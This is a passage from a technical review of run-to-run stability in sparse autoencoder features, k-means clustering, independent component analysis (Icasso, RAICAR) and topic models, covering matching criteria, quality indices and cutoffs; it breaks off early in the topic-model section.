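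cos(x, y) ≥ cos(x, z) cos(z, y) − √[(1 − cos²(x, z)) (1 − cos²(z, y))]

With both cosines at 0.7, the right-hand side is 0.49 − 0.51 = −0.02, which is the worst case. If x and y differ from z in unrelated ways, which is plausible in a space with hundreds of dimensions, their cosine will be close to the product, 0.49, and they will still fail to match at 0.7. To guarantee that any two matches of z match each other at 0.7, the cutoff for matching z would have to be about 0.92.

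As a result, when researchers pool features from several runs and remove duplicates one at a time, the number of "unique" features depends partly on the order of processing. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several SAEs this way, with a cosine of 0.7 as the criterion. With the x, y and z above, if z enters the pool first, x and y both count as duplicates of it and one feature remains. If x enters first, z is a duplicate but y is not, so two remain. Features that match far above the cutoff are much less affected.

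### What counts as the same feature

So far, two components have counted as "the same" if they point in similar directions. For SAEs there are several other criteria, and the right one depends on what the researcher wants to claim.

The decoder vector determines what a feature adds to the reconstruction, while the encoder determines when it fires. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) stresses that recovering one does not imply recovering the other. In a TopK SAE, a feature can have the right decoder direction but almost never fire, because other features have larger activations and fill the k places.

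Paulo and Belrose guard against this by running the Hungarian algorithm twice, once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder vectors. They count a feature as shared only if both matchings choose the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7. Under this strict definition, they find that 42% of features are shared for Pythia-160M. The cosine requirement matters because the best available partner may still be a poor match. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that both matchings can pick the same partner even when the similarity is only moderate.

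One can also run both SAEs on the same inputs and correlate the activations of two features. This is the natural test for a claim about which inputs a feature responds to. It can show much less agreement than comparing decoders does. For example, the TopK SAEs of Nelson and colleagues had similar dictionaries but often activated different features on the same input.

Under a looser definition, two runs agree if a group of features spans the same subspace in both. Suppose run A returns the three coordinate axes and run B returns (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) and (2/3, −1/3, 2/3). Run B's vectors are also at right angles to each other, but none has a cosine above 0.67 with any axis. With a matching cutoff of 0.7, no features match, even though both sets span the same three-dimensional space.

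To measure this on real SAEs, Gerasimov and colleagues take the main directions spanned by a group of features in one run and calculate how much of the corresponding group in another run those directions account for. Agreement at this level supports a claim about a region of activation space but not about any single feature in it, since the same region can be divided into features in many ways.

**Effect on the model.** Under the strictest definition, two features match if removing either one changes the model's output in nearly the same way. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested this on the image models DINOv2 and SigLIP. In each of three settings, Li trained five SAEs with different seeds, sampled 128 features from each and paired them with their Hungarian matches in the other four, giving 2,560 pairs. A pair passed if the squared difference between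 the two output changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change.

In the three settings, 12%, 41% and 70% of pairs passed. No pair passed unless its encoder and decoder cosines were both above 0.7, but in the worst setting 208 of the 512 pairs that met this condition still failed. Li also made copies of the SAEs that kept every decoder vector but reassigned the encoder rows among the features. None of the 640 pairs tested passed, even though all had a decoder cosine of exactly 1.

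Li's formula for the layer where the SAE sits explains much of this. Expanding the squared difference between what the two features add to the activations, relative to the size of the first feature's contribution, gives

error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ,

where c is the cosine between the decoder vectors, ρ is the cosine between the two features' activations across all inputs, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. Even with the most favourable r, the error cannot fall below 1 − c²ρ². To keep it under a quarter, cρ must be at least 0.87. A pair with a decoder cosine of 0.7 cannot achieve this even if the two features fire identically, so the usual cutoff accepts many pairs that are not interchangeable.

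This calculation takes little compute because it doesn't require running the rest of the model for every removed feature. On the first set of test images, it wrongly predicted the result of the full test for at most 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. It can't fully replace that test, though. For one pair the error was 0.18 at the layer but 0.45 at the output, and the discrepancy persisted on new images. The pass rates may not hold for language models, since Li's SAEs were trained on only 4,000 images.

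## Clustering: stability and the number of clusters

Most analysts who use k-means don't know the right number of clusters, K, in advance. A popular way to choose it is to run the algorithm many times for each candidate K and keep the K whose runs agree best. This method treats the most stable K as the right one, whereas the restart check treats only disagreement as informative.

### The standard procedure

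Von Luxburg describes a general recipe behind the many variants:

1. For each K from 2 up to some maximum, make several perturbed copies of the data, for example by drawing random subsamples or adding noise.
2. Cluster each copy into K clusters.
3. Measure the distance between every two of the resulting clusterings.
4. Average these distances. The average is the instability for that K.
5. Divide it by the instability of a baseline with no structure (normalization).
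6. Choose the K with the lowest normalized instability.

One common distance is the minimal matching distance, which is the share of points whose labels still differ after renumbering one run's clusters to match the other's as closely as possible.

Normalization matters because raw instability tends to grow with K on any data. With two clusters, the minimal matching distance can't exceed 0.5, because if two clusterings disagree on more than half the points, swapping the labels in one makes them agree on more than half. With K clusters the maximum is 1 − 1/K, which is 0.9 for ten clusters. Von Luxburg shows that instability rises with K even for points spread evenly over a square, so skipping step 5 biases the choice towards small K.

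Stability scores are usually normalized against one of two baselines. The first is the score obtained by clustering reference data without any groups, such as uniform noise or the original data with each coordinate shuffled separately. The second is the score obtained by shuffling the labels of the real clusterings. Shuffled labels are the weaker control, because even on data without groups, k-means runs follow the outline of the same cloud of points and so agree much more than shuffled labels do. Von Luxburg adds that in her experience normalization often has no effect, though she had not studied this thoroughly.

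The best-known forms of the procedure differ in what they compare. Ben-Hur and colleagues (2002) cluster overlapping subsamples and compare the clusterings on the points they share. Lange and colleagues (2004) use disjoint subsamples, so they must extend each clustering to the other's points, and they normalize with shuffled labels. Monti and colleagues (2003) introduced consensus clustering for gene-expression data. It draws many subsamples and records in a consensus matrix how often each pair of items shares a cluster, among the runs that included both. If all runs agree, every entry is 0 or 1.

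All three vary the data. With k-means they normally vary the start too, because each run draws new starting centres, so they mix the two sources of disagreement. Steinley's *Stability analysis in K-means clustering* (2008) instead collects the local optima that k-means reaches on a single data set and counts how often each pair of objects ends up in the same cluster. *A highly efficient multi-core algorithm for clustering extremely large datasets* (2010) tries to remove the effect of the start by restarting k-means repeatedly on each resampled data set and keeping only the best run. It then tests whether the kept runs agree more than a random baseline. If they don't, the analyst can reject clustering altogether, which is closer to testing whether the method applies than to choosing K.

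### The objection: stability may only detect ties

Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál (2006), in *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability*, asked what the procedure measures when data are plentiful and the optimizer always finds the lowest loss. They define stability by the expected distance between the clusterings of two independent samples as the sample size goes to infinity. Like Rakhlin and Caponnetto, they find that this distance goes to zero if the underlying distribution has a single best clustering. The best clustering of a large sample is close to the best clustering of the whole distribution, so the clusterings of two large samples are also close to each other. The proof does not assume that K is correct.

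They also prove a partial converse. If the distribution has a symmetry that turns each best clustering into a different one, then which of them fits a sample best is random, and the instability persists however large the sample is. They conjecture that any tie for best clustering has the same effect.

Their simplest example is data spread uniformly between 0 and 1. For every K, the best k-means solution is unique and cuts the interval into K equal pieces. Every K is therefore stable, although the data have no clusters.

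In another example, half the data lie uniformly between 0 and 4 and half between 12 and 16. With K = 3, k-means has to split one of the two intervals, and either choice gives the same loss, so the result is unstable. This is the desired outcome, since there are two clusters. But if the right interval holds slightly more of the data, splitting it gives a lower loss, and K = 3 becomes stable.

The objection concerns the limit of large samples, and many real data sets are far from it. If the intervals hold 49% and 51% of the distribution, splitting the heavier one gives an average squared distance of 0.823, against 0.843 for splitting the lighter one. In a sample of 100 points, splitting the lighter one will give the smaller average nearly half the time. It takes tens of thousands of points before splitting the heavier one almost always does.

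For restarts on a fixed data set, however, the objection applies at any sample size. An ideal optimizer would return the same answer every time for any K, unless two solutions tied for best. Otherwise, restarts disagree only because k-means does not always find the best solution. They can help choose K only if k-means stops at more varied local optima when K is wrong than when it is right.

### The reply: instability vanishes at different rates

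Shamir and Tishby answered the objection in a series of papers that von Luxburg summarizes. Instability may go to zero for every K, but it can do so faster for some K than for others. They multiply the instability by √n, where n is the sample size, and prove that the result converges to a limit that usually depends on K. If the limits for two candidates are 0.2 and 2, then with 10,000 points their instabilities are about 0.002 and 0.02, which are both small but still differ by a factor of ten.

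The limit is a sum over the borders between clusters. Each border contributes more when the data along it are dense, when its position varies a lot between samples and when the two centres are close together. If K is too large, at least one border cuts through a true cluster, where a small shift relabels many points. If K is right, the borders run through the gaps between clusters, but they also tend to do so when K is too small and k-means has merged whole clusters. The rate can therefore show that K is too large, but it is little help in detecting a K that is too small.

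Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) proved that the amount of data in a narrow band around the cluster borders limits the instability, so high instability implies dense borders. Von Luxburg explains that a border through a dense region can still be stable if the centres vary only in parallel with it, but she considers such cases artificial and expects them to be rare in practice.

No guarantee that covers all distributions can bound how far stability on a finite sample is from its limit, so in practice an analyst can't tell from the theory whether n is large enough. A ranking of K values by stability will also put some K first even when the data are uniform on an interval and no K should be preferred.

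### Five centres for four clusters

In *How the initialization affects the stability of the k-means algorithm*, Bubeck, Meila and von Luxburg drop the assumption of an ideal optimizer and study the algorithm that people run. They build on the tendency of starting centres to stay in the clusters where they began. If the clusters are well separated and each has at least one starting centre, the final clustering depends only on how many starting centres each cluster received, which they call the initial configuration.

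If data has four clusters of equal size and k-means places one of four centres in each, all runs agree. With five centres, one cluster receives two and is split. If each of the four clusters is equally likely to be split, two runs agree with probability ¼. With six centres, there are ten ways to distribute the two extra centres among the clusters, so agreement is even rarer.

In general, if configuration s has probability pₛ, two runs agree with probability Σ pₛ². Cordeiro de Amorim (2026), in *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++*, proves the corresponding result for the loss values that runs reach. With m possible values, two runs reach the same one with probability at least 1/m, and exactly 1/m only when all are equally likely. Uneven clusters therefore make an excessive K look more stable. If one large cluster received the fifth centre in 70% of runs and the other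 three in 10% each, two runs would agree 52% of the time instead of 25%.

The one-in-four figure also assumes that when two runs split the same cluster, they split it in the same place. This is reasonable for clusters on a line, but in the plane k-means can divide a round cluster at almost any angle, so agreement would be lower.

A graded score such as the adjusted Rand index makes the disagreement look much milder. Suppose each split divides a cluster in half. Two runs that split different clusters still give the same labels to three quarters of the points, and their adjusted Rand index is 0.82. The average over all pairs of runs, including those that agree exactly, is 0.86, so an analyst who accepts anything above 0.8 would accept five clusters. The analyst could detect the error by comparing this average with the index at K = 4, which is 1. This is a good reason to compare candidate values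 of K instead of relying on a fixed cutoff.

### What the theorem requires

The proof covers a mixture of two Gaussian clusters on a line, with infinite data and the same standard deviation σ for both. Bubeck and colleagues checked numerically a case in which the lighter cluster holds 20% of the data:

| | Two centres | Three centres |
|---|---|---|
| **Distance between the cluster means** | 7σ | 14.5σ |
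| **Where the centres start** | One within 2.5σ of each mean | At least one within 2.5σ of each mean, with the third equally likely to be near either |
| **Where they end** | One within 2.5σ of each mean | Two within 3.5σ of one mean, and which mean varies from run to run |
| **Result** | Stable | Unstable |

The argument shows that one step of k-means can't move the centres out of a defined region around the cluster means, so no number of steps can.

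Random starting centres often fail to meet the condition on the start. If four centres are chosen at random from the data points in four equal clusters, the chance that each lands in a different cluster is 4!/4⁴, or about 9%. For ten centres and ten clusters, it is about 0.04%. Some bad starts recover because a centre can move into a cluster that has none, but others get stuck. Poorly chosen starts can therefore make the correct K look unstable.

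The paper analyses a more careful way to initialize k-means, which draws more random centres than it needs, runs one step of k-means, discards the centres that attract few points, and then picks from the rest one at a time, each as far as possible from those already chosen. For Gaussian clusters on a line, and under further assumptions about their separation, this method puts at least one centre in every cluster with high probability, provided there are enough centres.

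The claim is still a conjecture in that work for more clusters and more dimensions. Instability also can't keep rising with K, because k-means becomes trivially stable again when there are almost as many centres as data points. Von Luxburg expects the theory to hold for around 10 true clusters but not for 100, and only when the clusters are compact. K-means can't represent long or curved clusters with one centre each, whatever the value of K.

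The theory also makes no prediction when K is too small. Some clusters then have no starting centre, and how the centres move between clusters depends on details of the data. In the example described earlier, K-means with K = 2 nearly always merges the same two of three equally large groups. Von Luxburg shows that the algorithm becomes unstable if one group holds 60% of the data and the other two hold 20% each.

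*Heterogeneity within high-risk trajectories* (2026) used a statistical model to sort college students into classes by mental health and measured how often bootstrap samples reproduced the classification. Stability was 0.983 for two classes, 0.972 for three, 0.921 for four, 0.828 for five and 0.920 for six. Two classes were the most stable, but the researchers chose four because two or three failed to separate a high-risk group that mattered for treatment. The choice is defensible, since a coarse grouping can be very stable and still hide a real distinction. This example isn't a test of stability selection, though, because the data have no known right answer.

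### Later work on where k-means gets stuck

Qian, Zhang and Chen (2020), in *Structures of Spurious Local Minima in k-means*, extend the analysis to any number of clusters in any number of dimensions. For equally weighted and very well-separated clusters, they prove that every local optimum combines a few patterns. One or more centres may share a true cluster, a single centre may sit at the average of several true clusters, or a centre may have almost no points. The argument also works when there are more or fewer centres than clusters.

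Their smallest example has three clusters, spread evenly over short intervals centred on −2, 0 and 2. Even with the correct K = 3, k-means can stop with two centres in the left cluster and one at 1, halfway between the other two clusters. If each interval extends 0.3 either side of its midpoint, the average squared distance to the nearest centre is 0.69, compared with 0.03 for the correct solution. Restarts could therefore disagree even though k-means suits the data perfectly, but comparing their losses would show that some had stopped at a worse solution.

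This doesn't complete the proof of Bubeck and colleagues, for two reasons. The theorem describes where the algorithm can stop but not how likely each stopping point is, so it doesn't give the probability that two runs agree. Its separation condition is also extreme. For four ball-shaped clusters, the distance between the two closest centres must be at least 230,400 times the radius of a ball. Qian and colleagues don't know whether the condition can be relaxed much, although their illustrations show the same patterns in ordinary-looking Gaussian clusters.

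### Does varying the start work as well as resampling?

Bubeck and colleagues used simulations to compare random starts with resampling. They generated data sets of 100 points and measured instability for K from 2 to 10 in three ways: with random starts on fixed data, with resampled data and fixed starts, and with both. On four balanced clusters in two dimensions, all three methods found the right number. They then tried four clusters holding 10%, 50%, 30% and 10% of the data, and ten clusters in ten dimensions. In both cases, instability had a clear minimum around the right K for the two methods with random starts, but not for resampling alone. They never saw a clear minimum with resampling alone when random starts didn't give one.

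This is the best evidence here that disagreement between restarts carries information about K that resampling can miss. It comes from only a few kinds of artificial data, all made of Gaussian clusters, which suit k-means.

Keeping the best of 50 starts made little difference, although they had expected it to hide the local optima and make a wrong K look stable. They concluded that analysts can save computing time by measuring stability on single runs. That advice applies only to choosing K, not to finding the best clustering once K is settled.

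### How often k-means gets stuck in practice

Steinley (2003) analysed 2 real and 810 simulated data sets and concluded that the k-means results from commercial statistics packages were most likely only locally optimal. At the time, the packages offered no reasonable way to restart k-means from other positions. *Benchmarking in cluster analysis* (2018) reports that three packages in this comparison usually returned local optima, or recovered the true clusters less well than a routine with many starts. An analyst who ran such a package once would have seen no disagreement between runs to warn of the problem.

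The number of different solutions can be very large. *Regional health care planning* (2013) grouped hospitals by their patients' patterns of use and their locations. With K = 50, 5,000 runs of k-means produced 5,000 different solutions. A run that combined k-means with a hierarchical method fitted better than any of them. The count may overstate the disagreement, because two solutions count as different if a single hospital changes group. With 50 clusters, exact repetition is too strict a standard, and a similarity score would be more informative.

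In other cases, a moderate number of starts solves the problem. *Spherical Double K-Means* (2025) tested a related method, which groups documents and words at the same time, on noisy simulated data with a known best solution. The method got stuck in a local optimum in 71% of trials with one start, 23% with five, 9% with ten and none with twenty.

Well-separated clusters can make it harder for k-means to find a good solution. Cordeiro de Amorim reports a benchmark by Fränti and Sieranoja in which repeating k-means 100 times cut the share of wrongly placed clusters from about 15% to 6%. K-means converged reliably when clusters overlapped heavily, but even many restarts could fail when clusters were well separated, presumably because centres can't cross the empty space between them. Raw disagreement between single runs can therefore be high on the data that k-means is meant for. K-means++, now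 a common default, reduces this problem by choosing starting centres that tend to lie far apart.

*Modified K-means Algorithm with Local Optimality Guarantees* (2025) found that standard k-means sometimes stops at solutions that are not even locally optimal, and proposed small changes that prevent this without increasing the computational complexity. A better stopping rule may therefore remove some of the disagreement between restarts.

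### Apparent clusters in unstructured data

The uniform interval suggests how stability can mislead in practice. With K = 2, k-means always cuts the interval near the middle. If the cut moves only within a band that holds 4% of the points, at least 92% of all pairs of points have a consensus of exactly 0 or 1. A plot of the consensus matrix then shows two sharp blocks, as it would for two real clusters.

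Şenbabaoğlu, Michailidis and Li (2014) applied consensus clustering, which biologists widely use to look for disease subtypes, to simulated data with a single peak and no subgroups. The resulting plots still appeared to show stable clusters. They recommended comparing results with those from simulated data that have the same correlations between genes but no clusters. They also proposed a score based on the share of pairs of samples with intermediate consensus values, which identified the true number of clusters better than the usual criterion.

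Their negative control is worth copying for any method, because it shows how much agreement the data's general shape produces by itself. The reference data need to share that shape. *Clusters that are not there* (2024) found in simulations that common clustering methods often detect false clusters when variables are correlated and skewed, as they frequently are in psychology. Uniform noise is neither correlated nor skewed, so as a baseline for such data it would be too easy to beat.

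### Keeping or dissolving single clusters

Hennig (2007) scores each cluster separately because an average over all clusters, like an average over SAE features, can't show which ones to trust. His method reruns the clustering on resampled data, finds the most similar new cluster for each original one, and averages the similarity over the reruns. It measures similarity with the Jaccard index, the number of points in both clusters divided by the number in at least one of them.

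The documentation of his software, the R package fpc, gives rough cutoffs for the average:

| Average Jaccard similarity | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| 0.85 or more | Highly stable |
| 0.75 to 0.85 | Stable |
| 0.6 to 0.75 | There may be a pattern, but its exact members are doubtful |
| Below 0.6 | Not to be trusted |

In a single rerun, a cluster counts as dissolved if its best match has a similarity of 0.5 or less.

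The same scores work for restarts, as in the example of four clusters fitted with five centres. Suppose the original run split the first cluster in half, and each rerun splits one of the four at random. Each of the three intact clusters returns whole in three quarters of the reruns, with a similarity of 1. In the rest, its best match is one of its halves, with a similarity of 0.5, so its average is 0.875, which is highly stable. Each half of the first cluster returns in only a quarter of the reruns, and otherwise its best match is the whole cluster, so its average is 0.625. With these scores, an analyst can identify the two doubtful clusters and keep the three real ones, rather than reject all five.

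The cutoffs can't detect an error that every run repeats, such as always merging the same two groups. The two halves of data spread uniformly over an interval would also score well, so single clusters need to be compared with unstructured data, just as whole clusterings do.

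## Independent component analysis: ranking components by how often they return

Hennig scores each cluster separately, and ICA users do the same with components. They need to because an ICA program returns as many components as the analyst asks for. If the data contain fewer sources, some components are only noise (*Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings with Automated Word Intruder*, 2022). Estimates of real sources also vary from run to run, despite the uniqueness theorems.

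Himberg and Hyvärinen's software package, Icasso, runs independent component analysis many times and looks for components that keep returning. Comparing the runs' losses would not be enough, since a loss describes a whole run. As Himberg and Hyvärinen point out in *ICASSO*, choosing the best run would not show which of its components are reliable.

### How Icasso works

1. Run FastICA, a widely used ICA algorithm, M times, with new random starting values, a new bootstrap sample, or both. With n components per run, this gives M × n estimates.
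2. Compute the absolute correlation between every two estimates.
3. Group the estimates by average-linkage clustering. Each estimate starts as its own cluster, and the program keeps merging the two clusters whose members are most similar on average. It stops at a chosen number of clusters, by default the dimension of the data after any reduction.
4. Score each cluster with a quality index.
5. Keep one representative per cluster, the estimate with the highest total similarity to the others in it.

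The representative should be more reliable than an estimate from any single run. But Aalto University's *Icasso documentation* notes that representatives are usually not exactly uncorrelated with one another, because they can come from different runs.

### The quality index

The index for a cluster C is the average similarity within the cluster minus the average similarity to all estimates outside it:

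I_q(C) = (1/|C|²) Σ_{i,j∈C} σᵢⱼ − (1/(|C||C′|)) Σ_{i∈C} Σ_{j∈C′} σᵢⱼ

Here σᵢⱼ is the absolute correlation between estimates i and j, C′ is the set of estimates outside the cluster, and vertical bars denote the number of estimates in a set.

Suppose an analyst makes 10 runs and finds a tight cluster of 10 estimates, which correlate at 0.95 with one another and at 0.05, on average, with the estimates outside. The first term of the index includes each estimate's correlation of 1 with itself, so it is (10 × 1 + 90 × 0.95)/100 = 0.955, and the index is 0.955 − 0.05 = 0.905. For a loose cluster of 10 estimates that correlate at 0.40 with one another and at 0.15 with those outside, the index is 0.46 − 0.15 = 0.31.

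The index measures how compact and isolated a cluster is, which is not quite the same as how often a component returns. A component that appears in only one of the 10 runs can form its own cluster. The first term of the index is then 1, and with an average outside similarity of 0.10 the index is 0.90, almost as high as for the tight cluster.

An analyst should therefore also check how many estimates each cluster contains. Wei, Bao and Fan (2022), in *Comparing the reliability of different ICA algorithms for fMRI analysis*, did this for two functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) brain scans, which track blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. They analysed each scan ten times with Icasso, using between 10 and 100 runs each time. On one scan, 21 of FastICA's 120 clusters had more or fewer estimates than there were runs, although its median quality index reached 0.95. Infomax, another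 popular algorithm with random starts, had no such clusters.

The index can also be high for components that are not stable at all. Suppose two of the sources are Gaussian, so ICA cannot separate them and each run returns a random rotation of the pair. If the clustering divides these estimates evenly in two, each cluster spans a quarter turn. The average similarity is then 8/π², or 0.81, within each cluster and 0.46 between the two. If these were the only components, the index would be the difference, 0.35. But the index subtracts the average similarity to all estimates outside the cluster, and most of those are uncorrelated with this pair. With 20 components per run, that average falls to 0.46/19, or about 0.02, and the index rises to about 0.79.

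### What random starts and bootstrap samples reveal

Running Icasso separately with random starts and with bootstrap samples can show whether a component is unreliable because of the search or because of the data. A component that returns across random starts but not across bootstrap samples with a fixed start probably reflects chance patterns in the data. If it returns only across the bootstrap samples, that suggests the fixed start kept leading to the same local optimum.

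Himberg and Hyvärinen tried Icasso on two minutes of magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. They reduced 122 channels to 20 dimensions and ran FastICA 15 times from random starts. The two most reliable components came from eye movements and the third from the heartbeat. The fifth and sixth came from biting, and the seventh from a digital watch. They could not explain the fourth, although it stayed among the top four every time they repeated the analysis. So the ranking picked out real sources, but none of the ones they identified was brain activity.

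Three indices meant to find the natural number of clusters gave 9, 12 and 21 for the same estimates, and Himberg and Hyvärinen preferred to leave the choice to the user.

Comparing random restarts can't test a deterministic algorithm, because it returns identical results on every run. Wei and colleagues also tested five deterministic ICA algorithms. On the same scan, each had at least one component whose correlation with its best match from Infomax was 0.52 or lower. The algorithms can't all be right, even though each of the five is perfectly repeatable. Infomax served as the reference because its runs agreed best, which doesn't prove that its components were correct. The study covered only two people.

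### RAICAR: one component from every run

An Icasso cluster can contain two estimates from one run and none from another. RAICAR (Ranking and Averaging Independent Component Analysis by Reproducibility), which Yang and colleagues published in 2008, rules this out. As Pendse and colleagues describe it, the method finds the two most similar components from different runs and adds the best match to either of them from each remaining run. It then removes all of these components and repeats the process until none are left. Each resulting set has exactly one component per run, and its reproducibility is the average absolute correlation over all pairs of runs. (Yang and colleagues ignored correlations below a threshold, a step that Pendse and colleagues dropped.)

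RAICAR's reproducibility score drops when a component is missing from some runs. Suppose a component returns in 8 of 10 runs with correlations of 0.95, and RAICAR fills the other two places with unrelated components that correlate at 0.1. Of the 45 pairs of runs, 28 match well and 17 don't, so the reproducibility, averaged over all pairs, is 0.63. Icasso could put the eight good estimates in their own cluster and give it an index of about 0.9.

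RAICAR still needs a cutoff, and Pendse and colleagues object that users chose it by eye or set it at an arbitrary value, such as half the highest reproducibility. A fixed cutoff also can't suit every study, because scores are much lower when the runs come from different people than when they all use one person's data. Their version, RAICAR-N, replaces the cutoff with a test against chance:

1. Pool the components from all runs and deal them out at random into new, artificial runs of the same size.
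2. Apply the RAICAR matching to the artificial runs and record the reproducibility scores.
3. Repeat this many times (they used 100) to get a null distribution.
4. For each real component, calculate the share of null scores that are at least as high as its own. This is its p-value, apart from a small correction that keeps it above zero.

Shuffling keeps the general character of the brain maps, so the baseline is harder to beat than random noise. It may even be too hard to beat, because if every component returned perfectly in 50 runs, an artificial run would still contain a copy of any given component nearly two thirds of the time, which raises the null scores. But the test also uses a threshold of 0.05 for each component without correcting for the number of components, so about two of 40 components would pass on average even if none were reproducible.

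Pendse and colleagues applied RAICAR-N to resting-state scans of 23 people, with 40 components per run. They looked for eight brain networks reported by an earlier study. With one run per person, four of the eight passed at the 0.05 significance level and two more came close. With 50 runs, each on the combined data of five randomly chosen people, all eight passed, along with six other components. Part of this improvement may come from overlap between the groups, since two random groups of five out of 23 share at least one person about 75% of the time.

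### Testing consistency between people

Hyvärinen and Ramkumar (2013), in *Testing Independent Component Patterns by Inter-Subject or Inter-Session Consistency*, run ICA once on each person's data and test whether components from different people are more similar than expected by chance. Their null hypothesis combines two kinds of failure. The algorithm may have returned a random rotation of the whitened data, or the people's brain patterns may have nothing in common.

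A beta distribution models the squared similarities that components would have by chance. Its one free parameter depends only on the average squared similarity between different people's components. A random rotation doesn't change this average, so it can be calculated from the real components without simulating any rotations.

The method then builds clusters with at most one component per person. To start a cluster, a pair of components must pass a test that limits the chance of even one false cluster in the whole analysis. With 10 people and 48 components each, there are 2,160 tests, so keeping that chance to 5% requires a p-value below about 0.00002. Adding another person's component to an existing cluster requires only p < 0.006, which limits the share of wrongly added components. The rule for new clusters is stricter because reporting a cluster that doesn't exist is the more serious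 mistake.

In simulations with both rates set at 10%, the share of wrongly added components stayed below 10%. The chance of a false cluster was at or below 10% in most cases but rose to 15% when the noise had many extreme values. On real resting-state scans of 10 people, with both rates set at 5%, the method found 36 clusters containing 31% of all components. The average cluster covered only about four people, so a significant component is shared by some people but not necessarily all.

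The test doesn't distinguish artifacts from other components, and Hyvärinen and Ramkumar warn that artifacts can form consistent clusters too. In his software's instructions, Hyvärinen also tells users not to combine the test with Icasso, probably because the test assumes that each person's components are exactly uncorrelated and Icasso's representative components usually are not.

### Choosing the number of components

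Kairov, Cantini and colleagues (2017), in *Determining the optimal number of independent components for reproducible transcriptomic data analysis*, used the quality index to decide how many components to extract from gene-expression data, which record how active thousands of genes are in each sample. They studied 37 cancer data sets totaling 13,027 samples. For each number of components from 2 to 100, they ran ICA 100 times, clustered the results and sorted the components from most to least stable.

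Choosing the number of components with the highest average stability, as in clustering, would favour very few components, because the average tends to fall as the number grows. The ten most stable components hardly change, but more and more of the added ones are unstable. Kairov and colleagues therefore fitted two straight lines to the sorted stability values from all settings, a steep one for settings where stability declines evenly and a flatter one for the long tail of unstable components. The lines cross at what they call the most stable transcriptome dimension, where the average stability was usually about 0.6.

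The recommended number of components for the largest breast cancer data set was 29, which didn't suit every known biological signal. A component linked to cell division appeared clearly and remained stable even with 100 components. An immune component appeared with as few as four, and more specific immune signals also appeared from 30 onwards. But a signal linked to inflammation became reliably detectable only with more than 38 components, so an analyst who stopped at 29 could have missed it. Kairov and colleagues warn mainly against extracting far too few components, and they found that going well above the recommended number did little harm to the known signals.

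In brain imaging, too, the results depend on the number of components. Hyvärinen and Ramkumar cite an earlier finding that the default-mode network, a set of regions active at rest, appears as a single component when the data have 10 dimensions but can split into four when they have 50. The single component and the four could all be reproducible, in which case restarts cannot show which level of detail is right.

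*Optimal dimensionality selection for independent component analysis of transcriptomic data* (McConn, Lamoureux and colleagues, 2021) introduces another way to choose the number of components for gene-expression data. *Pan-Genome Analysis of Transcriptional Regulation in Six Salmonella enterica Serovar Typhimurium Strains* uses this method, running FastICA 100 times for each candidate number. A component counts as robust if its estimates form a dense cluster, with at least 50 estimates correlating at about 0.9 or higher with a centre point. For each candidate number, the researchers then compare how many components consist of a single gene with how many correlate above 0.7 with components from the largest decomposition.

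### Cutoffs in practice

Brain-imaging studies often keep components with a quality index above 0.8. Neither Himberg and Hyvärinen nor the Icasso documentation gives a fixed cutoff, so 0.8 is a convention. It is also less strict than it looks, because with 50 components per run, the two inseparable Gaussian sources described above would have an index of about 0.80.

Other cutoffs apply to different quantities, so their values are not comparable:

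| Use | Rule | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Icasso in brain imaging | Quality index above 0.8 | Convention |
| RAICAR | Half the highest reproducibility, or a choice by eye | Convention |
| Wei and colleagues | Correlation of 0.9 between matched components | An earlier RAICAR study and inspection of the matches |
| Gene expression | At least 50 close estimates in 100 runs | Standard settings of the procedure |
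| RAICAR-N | p < 0.05 for each component | Shuffled components |
| Hyvärinen and Ramkumar | 5% for each of the two error rates | A model of chance similarity |

Wei and colleagues had an empirical reason for their correlation cutoff. At correlations of 0.88 or below, some components matched two components of the reference result about equally well, while others matched none. Other studies often use the default cutoff. *The human vestibular cortex*, an fMRI study that repeated ICA 30 times, used RAICAR's default of 0.5.

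### Are reliable components meaningful?

Kairov and colleagues found that the more stable components, those ranked within the recommended number, were more likely to reappear in independent data sets. This is the best evidence that reliability matters. It is stronger than agreement between restarts because other studies don't share the same noise.

A component may return in every run and still reveal nothing about how genes work together if a single gene dominates it. *Bacterial stress rewires diatom chronobiology and ecosystem function*, which studied 10,815 genes in 213 samples, counted robust components in which one gene had more than twice the weight of any other.

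A reliable component also may not correspond to a single process. In *A group model for stable multi-subject ICA on fMRI datasets*, Varoquaux, Sadaghiani and colleagues (2010) see no theoretical basis for assuming that it does in brain imaging. They also question whether independence is the right criterion, since no brain system works in complete isolation.

Researchers who apply ICA to word embeddings, the vectors that represent words in language software, face the same two questions of whether a component returns across runs and whether people can interpret it. *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA* (2024) uses Icasso to find components that return and treats them as consistent axes of meaning. The 2022 study of word embeddings examined interpretability with a word intruder test, in which a judge has to spot the one word that does not belong with a component's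 top words.

Real sources can also be too weak to find. In *Using Independent Component Analysis to detect exoplanet reflection spectrum from composite spectra* (2019), Di Marcantonio, Morossi and colleagues used Icasso to separate the light of the star 51 Pegasi from its planet's reflected light, which is at least 10,000 times fainter. They recovered the star's light but could not firmly detect the planet's, mainly because the observations were too noisy.

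## Topic models and non-negative matrix factorization

Collapsed Gibbs sampling, which analysts use to fit the topic model latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), redraws each word's topic at random throughout the run. Two runs with the same starting assignments can therefore produce different topics, whereas k-means and FastICA involve no chance once they have their starting values. In theory, a sampler that ran forever would visit every plausible set of topics in proportion to its probability. Real runs make a few hundred or a few thousand passes and tend to stay near the first good solution they find.

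In *Stability of Topic Modeling via Matrix Factorization*, Belford, Mac Namee and Greene (2017) ran LDA 100 times with seven topics on 11,527 New York Times articles and grouped the articles by main topic. No two runs produced identical groups, and only 0.3% of pairs of runs came close.

### Comparing topics

The usual comparison applies the Jaccard index to the ten most probable words of each topic. These are the sports topics from two of the LDA runs that Belford and colleagues list:

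| Run | Ten most probable words |
|---|---|
| First | game, team, season, play, coach, games, points, players, against, football |
| Fourth | game, season, team, yankees, games, play, mets, nets, left, league |

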